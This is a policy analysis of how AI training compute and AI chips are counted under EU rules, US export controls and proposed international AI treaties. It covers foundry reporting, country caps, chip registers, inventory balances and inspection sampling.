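Few companies could reach either threshold with a model this large. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a company achieved 40% of that, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Applying a ratio requires knowing the original total, which many developers don't publish. When the total is unknown, the EU guidelines reportedly substitute one-third of the compute threshold for the relevant class of model. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, so the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, a modifier that didn't know the original total would face a threshold one-twelfth as high as a modifier that did.

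Neither ratio depends on how widely people use the resulting model. A company that copies the original model onto a million computers without changing it uses no training compute.

### Would a count of copies be useful?

Counting copies would first require a definition of a copy. Suppose a cloud company buys one licence for a model with 400 billion weights and runs it on 5,000 H100s. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes 400 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. If each group of eight holds the whole model, the company has one licence, perhaps one master file, and 625 working copies.

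Now compare this with a small open model of 8 billion weights. Ten thousand people download it, and each runs it for one hour a month on one H100. The large model runs all month, or 720 hours:

| Measure | Small open model | Large licensed model | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies | 10,000 | 625 | 0.06 |
| H100-hours per month | 10,000 | 3.6 million | 360 |
| Text produced, relative to the small model | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

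The last row uses the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per weight for each token. The large model has 50 times as many weights, so it produces a fiftieth as much text per H100-hour if both use the chips equally well.

Compute is the better measure of how much hardware a model occupies. It is less useful for measuring how much work the model does, because a smaller or more efficient model can do more with the same chips. Identical weights can also perform very differently. Ríos and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored between roughly 0% and 85% on the same set of science questions, depending on which company ran it. A score near zero is more likely to reflect a faulty setup than a weaker chip, but a count of copies or H100-hours would still include the faulty service in full.

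Compute used to run models is also difficult to observe from outside. An inspector who finds 5,000 busy H100s can't tell from the chips alone whether they are running an American model, running a Chinese one or training a new one. Ríos and colleagues report that the reverse is sometimes possible, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences can be large enough to identify the hardware from a model's answers. This could help with a service that outsiders can query, but not with a copy that a company keeps to itself.

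For security, possession of the weights matters more than either measure. A government that wants to keep a model's weights from a rival has failed once the rival has a single copy, and further copies make almost no difference. The government therefore needs a list of who holds the weights and where, which is close to what the Diffusion Rule's storage conditions required. Nobody can keep such a list for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can pass it on.

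## What do US export rules make companies count and report?

US export rules already make companies list who receives advanced chips, including chips that never enter the United States, and send those records to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The records don't add up to a count of the world's AI chips, because the rules differ in their units, their exemptions and how they assign a chip to a country.

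### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A B200 that travels from Taiwan to Mexico doesn't appear in American customs data, but US export law applies to it anyway, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In the background to a related rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives two ways for a foreign-made chip to fall under it:

- The chip is the "direct product" of certain technology or software that US export law covers.
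- The factory that makes the chip, or a major component of that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

The rule applies so widely mainly because of the second condition. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but the bureau says that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools.

Neither condition depends on the designer's nationality or on who pays whom. If TSMC made B200s under licence instead of under contract, it would use the same machines, so US law would apply in the same way.

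A chip can fall under US law without needing an export licence. Whether it needs one depends on its performance, destination and recipient. In 2022 the licence requirement covered AI chips going to China. By autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it covered about 40 countries and also applied worldwide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

The AI chip controls don't cover chips below the performance thresholds, though separate controls cover shipments to certain blacklisted companies. The AI chip controls also exclude any foreign chip made entirely without American technology. The bureau called it "extremely challenging" to exceed the thresholds without that technology, but this gap will grow if Chinese factories replace their American machines. US law may cover dies that SMIC makes for Huawei with American equipment, but the bureau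 can hardly expect SMIC to report them.

### What a foundry must presume

Unlike the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 requires some counting of chips. It is meant to stop customers from lying to a foundry about what they are ordering, as Sophgo did.

Foundries already treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign, but the bureau concluded that this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance thresholds, and a customer can order a modest die and have another company package it into something more powerful. A foundry also can't always check the design, because its contract may bar it from analysing the files and performance is hard to judge from them.

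The 2025 rule therefore starts from facts that a foundry can verify:

1. The foundry checks how it makes the chip. The rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with transistors that aren't flat.
2. It presumes that any such chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres.
3. It looks for one of three permitted ways to rebut the presumption.
4. If none applies, it must follow all the rules for controlled AI chips, including any licence requirement.

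The presumption does not apply if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". The bureau's original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed friendly country, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agrees to supply information through the foundry. Since 13 April 2026, a designer must also have applied for approved status to count as authorised, and it loses authorised status 180 days after applying.

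The other two ways depend on a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries and Macau, or one of 24 approved packaging companies does so. Whoever packages it then attests that the finished package is below the limit:

approximate transistors in a die = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die

The density in this formula is what the manufacturing process can achieve, so a foundry can do the calculation without opening the design files. The count is for the whole package. The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. With an invented density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the results would be:

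| Invented package | Approximate transistors | Rebutted in 2026? | Rebutted in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die of 250 mm², with HBM | 25 billion | Yes | Yes |
| One die of 320 mm², without HBM | 32 billion | No | Yes |
| Two dies of 250 mm², with HBM | 50 billion | No | No |

The last row shows why the rule counts by package. Either die would pass on its own, but together they could make a powerful AI chip, as the two dies in Huawei's 910C do.

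### What the foundry reports

Every quarter, a foundry has to send the bureau a report on the controlled chips it makes for authorised designers. The report gives each designer's name, address and contact, along with a completed vetting form. It also describes each category of chip, with product names, model numbers if the foundry knows them, and the quantity sold that quarter. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025.

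Foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers, so the reports could be a useful census of small designers but leave out the large ones. Of the six companies in Epoch AI's sales dataset, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google were on the approved list from the start. The other two, Huawei and Cambricon, are Chinese and can't become authorised. So the quarterly reports should contain none of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in that dataset.

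The bureau reasoned that it had already vetted the approved companies and could follow them through licensing and trade data. It also kept the power to require reports from them later. Exempting them makes sense for catching another Sophgo, which would be an unfamiliar customer, but it means the reports can't be used to measure total output.

### A chip made for a licensee

The rule's preamble refers throughout to a chip's "designer" and doesn't discuss companies that license a design from someone else, so readers have to infer how the rule treats such companies.

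If TSMC bought the right to make B200s and sold them itself, little would change under the rules. TSMC would still fit the bureau's description of the companies subject to the presumption, which is manufacturers of chips "designed by another party". Nvidia would still be the designer, and because it is approved, no quarterly report would be due.

It is harder to tell whether a fabless licensee counts as the designer. Suppose a start-up in Singapore licensed a complete accelerator design from an approved American company and ordered the chips from TSMC. If the American company counted as the designer, the start-up's order would avoid both the presumption and the report. That would defeat the rule's purpose, because the danger comes from the customer who receives the chips. A cautious foundry would probably treat the start-up as the designer, or ask the bureau.

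A company that puts a licensed core into its own larger chip, as Tenstorrent's customers may do, is a clearer case. It designed the chip, so it would need its own approved or authorised status. A Chinese licensee such as Hygon couldn't get either status, no matter whose design it used.

### A national cap that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule, published a day before the foundry rule took effect, came closest to a count by country. It set a cap, widely reported as about 50,000 H100e, for most countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. The reported cap equals roughly 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), or 20,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.5 H100e each.

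The cap depended on where the chips went. A B200 in a Brazilian data centre would have used up part of Brazil's allowance.

A buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100e in a calendar year without any of it counting against its country's cap. That was enough for a university or an ordinary business, and it spared the bureau many minor applications. But 30 buyers that each took the maximum would together have received 51,000 H100e in a year, more than the whole cap. A country's official count could therefore have been 50,000 while its data centres held twice as many. Someone could also have set up 30 companies to use the exemption and put all of the uncounted chips in one building.

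To close this gap, the bureau would have had to add up small orders as well and check whether the buyers had a common owner. It never had to do this, because it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the small-order exemption among the provisions removed.

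### The foundry rule in 2026

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule also weakened the foundry rule, perhaps by accident. The foundry rule required TSMC to presume that an unknown customer's chip was a controlled AI chip. That presumption matters only if a controlled AI chip needs a licence for its destination, and the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If that requirement no longer applied, a foundry might be free to ship dies to an unvetted designer in a country that no other US licence requirement covered.

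Observers disagreed about how serious this was. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes the former State Department official Chris McGuire as saying that foundries no longer had to apply the extra scrutiny. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China called the rule ambiguous and asked the bureau to confirm that it still applied. He also said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow it. Both could be right, since a company may follow a rule even if it doubts that the rule can be enforced.

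The best-known enforcement case predates the rule. The chairman's letter says TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty over dies it made for Sophgo in 2023 and 2024.

The bureau settled the question in its November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packagers now need a licence to send an advanced chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The bureau also removed the transistor-count routes for designers based, or with parent companies, in countries where AI chips need a licence. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) identifies these countries as three country groups, one of which includes China.

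TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will stop some work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain US licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked them.

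Critics say the rule now catches far too much. A source told Nikkei that it affects chips for phones and self-driving cars and will delay deliveries to start-ups across Asia. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't become authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from third countries quickly.

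The critics have a point about accuracy, because manufacturers have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years and most chips made with them have nothing to do with AI. The presumption is defensible as a way to make customers identify themselves, but adding up all the chips that foundries had to presume were controlled would greatly overstate the number of AI chips.

### The 50% rule for sales to China

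In January 2026 the bureau began to consider individual applications to sell certain AI chips to China, which it had previously expected to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips that meet both of these limits:

- TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must report how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, and name any intended remote users in China and seven other countries. It must also have an independent American laboratory test every shipment. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, so it doesn't count every chip.

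The change covers only exports from the United States. The bureau still expects to refuse shipments to China from anywhere else, so an H200 made in Taiwan and bound for China has to enter the United States, pass the test and leave again. American customs should therefore see these chips enter and leave. The chips are probably also subject to the 25% tariff the United States imposed the same month, since its exemptions mostly cover chips for domestic use. If so, tariff records may be a better guide to H200s sold to China than to those used in the United States.

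#### Working out the cap

For each application, the exporter has to show that sales to China stay within a limit:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both totals are for the same product. The American one runs from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Suppose a company has shipped 300,000 units of a chip with a TPP of 16,000 to US customers, and 40,000 to China:

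| Step | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped to US customers | 300,000 × 16,000 | 4.8 billion |
| Cap for China and Macau | 0.5 × 4.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Already exported | 40,000 × 16,000 | 0.64 billion |
| Still allowed | 2.4 billion − 0.64 billion | 1.76 billion |

Dividing 1.76 billion by 16,000 gives 110,000 more chips. With a single model, the TPP cancels out and the cap is half the number of chips sold at home, or 150,000.

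The unit could matter if an application covered two models. Suppose the company had also shipped 100,000 units of a second chip, with a TPP of 20,000, to US customers. Pooling the two would raise the cap to 3.4 billion TPP, enough for 212,500 of the first chip, while separate caps would allow only 150,000. The preamble describes the limit as half of the shipments "of that product", which favours separate caps.

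It is less clear which chips count as American sales. Nvidia might sell an H200 to a server maker in Mexico whose finished server goes to an American data centre. If that chip counts as an American sale, Nvidia has to learn from other companies where the chip ended up. Outsiders can't check the total, because Nvidia doesn't publish sales figures that detailed.

#### How many chips would that allow?

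IFP worked out the cap from Epoch AI's sales estimates. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and IFP assumed that roughly half were H200s, since these didn't ship in large numbers until the third quarter of 2024. It then assumed that 75% of them were in the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500 H200s

The same method gives 29,600 MI325Xs, for a total of about 817,000. IFP raised its upper estimate to one million in case more than 75% of the chips were in the United States or Epoch AI had missed some sales.

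The assumption that half were H200s is the weakest part of the estimate. If the true share was 40%, the cap for H200s would be 645,000, and at 60% it would be about 970,000. Nvidia could resolve this with one figure, which it has to give the bureau when it applies. IFP doubts that the cap will grow much, because American customers have moved on to newer chips.

#### The certificate on foundry capacity

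Certification requirements may limit sales before the cap does. The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

The bureau didn't say how to test this. IFP suggests treating chips in stock separately from newly made ones. Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock in early 2026, if it had sold none of the 700,000 reported in late 2025 or the 250,000 made since. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at current prices, so exporting them might do no harm.

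Making new H200s, however, could reduce B200 production, because both chips use the same kind of memory. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so 100,000 H200s for China could take the memory for 75,000 B200s. Because a B200 is much faster, American buyers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. These figures are maximums, since they assume that memory makers can't increase production at all. But IFP reports that the main suppliers had sold out for 2026, which makes it hard to see how Nvidia could honestly certify a large new production run.

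An exporter also doesn't have access to most of the facts it is certifying. Nvidia knows how much capacity it has booked at TSMC, but not what TSMC would do with that capacity if Nvidia gave it up. IFP recommends that the bureau ask TSMC and the memory makers directly.

### Counting by the parent company's headquarters

On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on Chinese companies that buy chips outside China. An advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore counts as Chinese, although customs would record the chip as a Malaysian import.

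The bureau described this as a reminder of a requirement dating from 2023. Many companies seem to have thought the requirement had lapsed when the bureau stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Tolomia cites a source in the chip supply chain, quoted by Reuters, who said hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such buyers in about a year. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the bureau had already sent it a letter stating the requirement. Data centres could keep using the chips they had.

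This rule still covered only who buys chips, so Chinese companies could keep renting them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The November rule extends the headquarters test to renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies covered by that test, such as Chinese developers, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or 333 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The rule adds up data centres that share work over a network, so splitting the chips between such sites doesn't avoid the threshold.

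To apply the threshold, data centres have to measure computing power by the nationality of the user's parent company, which few published counts include. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters should obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns them. If a data centre already rents more than the threshold to such companies, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

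Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, though Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that users of the exemption also have reporting duties. The exemption could leave a large amount of hardware outside the licensing system, since companies such as ByteDance depend on recommendation systems.

The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, pointing out that the 2023 text applied to chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China and never expressly mentioned computing services. The dispute affects whether past deals were legal.

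The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Over time, the licences and reports could give the bureau a fairly full record of new chips entering the five countries, though not of chips already there.

### Bills before Congress

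None of these rules creates a register of individual chips or requires chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell the bureau if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over rented computing power. According to WilmerHale, the bill was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and the bureau had supported it. That support may help anyone who challenges the November rule in court, because it suggests that the bureau once thought it needed a new law.

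Two other bills concern sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, failed in late 2025, though the January rule's supply certificate has a similar purpose. IFP described the AI OVERWATCH Act as an active proposal in March 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

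## How should an international agreement count chips made abroad or under licence?

Several groups of researchers have proposed that an international agreement on AI include a register of individual chips, which American law lacks. Most of the proposals would have each state declare the chips in its own territory, regardless of who designed, made or owns them. This settles most questions about foreign and licensed production, but it leaves a gap when a company licenses a design to a maker in a state outside the agreement.

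### What states would declare

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) bases chip declarations on nuclear treaties, under which most states declare the nuclear material in their territory and let inspectors check it. In Baker's hypothetical treaty, states would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also declare the machines that make such chips. They could keep data-centre chips only at factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit. Baker offers this to show that such a count is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

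Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, and inspectors would monitor the chips to enforce the ban.

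The draft covers any set of AI chips, on one site or networked together, that has more computing power or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. The memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes, partly corrects for the fact that H100-equivalents (H100e) don't count memory. Sixteen H200s would be within the computing limit, but the draft would cover even ten of them because their combined memory is 1,410 gigabytes.

Each state that joins would have four main duties:

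- Within 120 days, it moves all covered chips to declared sites and submits a register. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their network connections, and their serial numbers where available.
- It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and waits for approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors may watch the move.
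- It counts broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Without the rule on broken chips, a state could write off 5,000 chips as scrap and later repair them. Baker also worries that states could fake the destruction of chips, and suggests having inspectors watch chips being destroyed or making states store old chips until they are obsolete.

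The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic given Scher and colleagues' own estimates. They expect to register clusters of 10,000 H100e on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year.

Under the draft, inspectors would also follow new chips from the fabrication of the processor and its memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared site. A factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar factory inspections, which could check that a plant stays within a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs.

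### What about licences?

Neither Baker's outline nor the draft treaty's articles on chips mention manufacturing licences, and usually they don't need to. If an Indian factory makes chips to an American design, India has to admit inspectors to the factory and register the chips it keeps, whether the factory works under contract or under licence.

The gap appears when a company in a member state licenses a chip design to a factory in a state outside the agreement. The draft sets a presumption against selling chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, but a design is neither. A separate article forbids members to share prohibited research, which includes the design of more efficient AI chips. That might block a licence for a new chip, but it's unclear whether it would block one for an existing chip such as the B200. The opening article denies outsiders access to AI chip "manufacturing capabilities",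 and a lawyer could argue that this includes designs.

A clause specifying who reports what would be safer. The licensor's state could report each licence, including the licensee, design, factory and permitted quantity, while the state where the chips are installed counts the chips. Keeping separate lists would prevent anyone from counting a licence as extra chips. SIPRI's arms register similarly records the year of a licence separately from the deliveries.

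### Five ways to assign a chip to a country

The draft treaty mainly limits what people do with chips, so for most purposes knowing where the chips are is enough. A treaty could instead give each country a quota, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for warship tonnage. The counting rule could then determine which countries were over their quota.

Five cases show how much the rules differ. The diverted die follows the Huawei case, and the others are invented.

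- **Contract-made chip:** A French company buys an American-designed chip that a Taiwanese foundry made under contract, and runs it in France.
- **Licence-built chip:** An Indian company buys the right to make an American design, then makes the chip and runs it in India.
- **Unlicensed copy:** A Chinese company copies an American design without permission, then makes the chip and runs it in China.
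- **Diverted die:** A Chinese company uses a front customer to get dies of its own design from a Taiwanese foundry, and runs the finished chip in China.
- **Rented chip:** An American cloud company puts an American-designed, Taiwanese-made chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer.

| Counting rule | Contract-made | Licence-built | Unlicensed copy | Diverted die | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
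| Designer or licensor | US | US | US | China | US |
| Place of fabrication | Taiwan | India | China | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Location of the chip | France | India | China | China | Malaysia |
| Owner's headquarters | France | India | China | China | US |
| User | France | India | China | China | China |
| SIPRI's rule | US to France | US to India | Omitted | Omitted | No transfer |

The last row applies SIPRI's rule by analogy, on the assumption that the seller's country is the supplier of the contract-made chip. SIPRI leaves out weapons whose supplier or licensor didn't agree to the transfer, so the same rule would omit the unlicensed copy and the diverted die. Omitting them would be a serious flaw in an AI treaty, because an unlicensed chip can train a model as well as a licensed one, and a state that planned to cheat would have every reason to prefer uncounted chips. The rented chip isn't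 a transfer because the American company never hands it over.

Any of the other rules would count each chip once if every state used the same rule and knew all the facts. If states used different rules, they could count a chip twice or miss it. For example, if the United States counted by designer and India by location, both would declare the licence-built chip. If the United States declared only chips on its own soil and Malaysia declared only chips that Malaysian companies own, neither would declare the rented chip, which is in Malaysia but belongs to an American company. If the two states swapped rules, both would declare it.

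States also can't always find out the facts a rule depends on. Nvidia can report its own sales, but it can't report copies it doesn't know about. A designer rule would also need a way to treat a chip that contains a core licensed from another designer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so counting chips by where they are made works well for new ones. But a factory's records don't show where a chip is three years later.

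Owners can conceal their ownership through subsidiaries. A chip's users may change every hour, and an idle chip has no user. If two developers share a chip equally, the count should assign half of it to each.

Location is the best basis for the main count. An inspector can check it by visiting, and the host state has the legal power to let the inspector in. Chips in transit need an extra rule, for instance that they stay on the sender's register until the receiver confirms arrival. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that gathering chips in fewer places makes verification easier, and that the chips' location matters more for this than who owns or uses them.

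The register should still record each chip's designer, factory, owner and main users as additional information. A count by location alone would attribute the rented chip to Malaysia and not show that a Chinese developer depends on it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish three checks: where a chip is, who acquires or gets access to it, and what they use it for. They examine methods for each check that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls, and they think the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement.

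The draft treaty's opening article lets only member states "own or operate" AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision, but the treaty's register has no field for a chip's owner or user. An inspector couldn't tell from the register whether a chip in Malaysia belonged to a company from a state outside the agreement. The registry that Scher and Thiergart describe would help, because data-centre operators would have to list the chips they own and report changes of ownership. Scher and colleagues would, however, let outsiders rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. They would ban renting only if necessary.

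### Checking production against inventories

Factories know how many chips they made, and data centres know how many they have. Inspectors can compare the two with a simple balance:

expected stock = opening stock + output + imports − exports − certified destruction

Here is an invented year for one country:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Output | +200,000 |
| Imports | +300,000 |
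| Exports | −100,000 |
| Certified destruction | −50,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,350,000 |

If the country's sites list 1,340,000 chips, 10,000 are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, exported them without notice or thrown them away without a certificate, or a clerk may have made a mistake. The balance doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives inspectors a reason to investigate.

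In the agreement, imports and exports have to mean physical movements of chips, not changes of ownership as in the new national-accounts manuals. Each export should also match an import in another country's register. The draft treaty would require both the sending and receiving states to coordinate with the technical body on the route and receipt. This should produce fewer mismatches than the UN arms register, which relies on voluntary returns.

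#### Dies and scrap

A country that fabricates dies and sends them abroad for packaging needs a separate balance for dies, because otherwise its output and imports would be counted in different units.

Packaging failures also complicate the count. Suppose a plant receives 400,000 dies, enough for 200,000 two-die chips. If 75% survive packaging, the rate that industry sources gave for Huawei's 910C, the plant should deliver 150,000 chips. A plant that claimed 75% but achieved 90% would have 180,000 and could report the extra 30,000 as scrap.

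To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the failed packages as well as the finished chips. The draft treaty's rule on defective chips, read literally, would allow this examination. Nuclear inspectors face a similar task, since a fuel plant's inventory can include rejected material and scrap as well as finished fuel.

#### Testing the site lists

A site's list may itself be false. Baker describes a test, proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. For one round of checks, the sample they need is approximately:

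sample size = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, *m* is the fraction of listed chips that are missing, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 10,000 of a million listed chips are missing, *m* is 0.01, and inspectors need to check only 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding a missing one. If only 100 are missing, they need to check about 23,000.

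This test finds listed chips that are missing from the building. To find unlisted chips in the building, Baker would have inspectors count the chips in server rooms, look for hidden rooms and check what leaves the site during a visit.

#### An unknown opening stock

Suppose the country in the example had another 100,000 chips on the first day and hid them. It still declares an opening stock of 1,000,000, so the expected stock is still 1,350,000. The hidden chips are missing from both sides of the comparison every year.

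Inspectors might instead reject the declaration and make their own estimate, say 900,000 to 1.1 million. The expected stock would then be 1.25 to 1.45 million. The sites' total of 1.34 million would fit within that range even if 110,000 chips were missing.

Any agreement that starts now would face this problem. Scher and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. Scher and colleagues propose reconstructing the stock from several years of sales records held by chip designers, distributors and server makers. Public estimates, such as Epoch AI's data on chip owners and data centres, could provide a cross-check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists that data among its sources.

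But sales records are least reliable for diverted chips, whose buyers lied about where the chips were going. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China exchange confidential lists of data centres and their capacities each year before any treaty takes effect. Inspectors could then compare the opening declarations with these lists.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total, so the opening stock matters even though new chips quickly outnumber old ones. This is right in the early years, when 100,000 hidden chips could still train a large model. The problem should shrink as the hidden chips wear out, provided that nobody can replace them secretly.

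#### A hidden factory

Now suppose that the opening stock is correct but a secret factory makes 40,000 chips a year for a secret data centre. Declared output and the total from the declared sites are both too low by 40,000, so the books balance at 1,350,000 chips although the country has 1,390,000.

A declared factory that under-reports its output would have the same effect on the balance, but inspectors have more ways to catch it. Baker suggests putting instruments on the production machines, checking the materials the factory buys, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that a factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how much it could make.

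That limit can be loose. Suppose a factory's machines can process 12,000 wafers a year, with 60 dies on each. That makes 720,000 dies, enough for 360,000 two-die chips. If the factory reports making 200,000, the gap of 160,000 could be due to idle capacity, failed dies, phone chip production or cheating.

Inspectors looking for an undeclared factory have to rely on evidence such as satellite images, purchases of materials, and sales of chipmaking machines. Machine sales are the most promising of these, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such equipment could probably prevent covert production for years. Wasil and colleagues are less confident in customs data, which a state could evade by making chips at home or using older ones.

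Nuclear inspections have shown the same weakness. Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the standard inspection agreements. But inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under those agreements repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, including those in Iraq. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. A chip agreement would probably depend on intelligence tips too, however good its accounts were.

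### Objections to a chip register

#### Trade secrets

A foundry has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its production data, which could reveal how many of its chips fail and what its customers are planning. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only limited access. Baker notes that states have disclosed more sensitive information: nearly all disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

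These precedents are convincing for data centre locations but less so for failure rates, which inspectors need in order to check the scrap. As a compromise, inspectors could examine the production records on site and report only whether the balance holds. For sensitive data centres, such as military ones, the draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

#### The burden of inspections

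Baker calculated that the direct cost of inspections would be roughly the same as for nuclear inspections, or lower. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and the world has an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres. At that rate, inspectors could visit each one nearly three times a year even if there were 1,000.

However, Baker was counting large data centres, and the draft treaty covers much smaller groups of chips. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building, so many universities and medium-sized companies would be on the register. Scher and colleagues propose that small owners move their chips into shared, monitored data centres and use them remotely. They don't consider this a heavy burden, because cloud customers already work that way, but owners who bought their own hardware to keep data in-house may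 disagree.

Chips that report their own location could reduce the number of visits. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another chip impersonate it.

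#### Chips below the threshold

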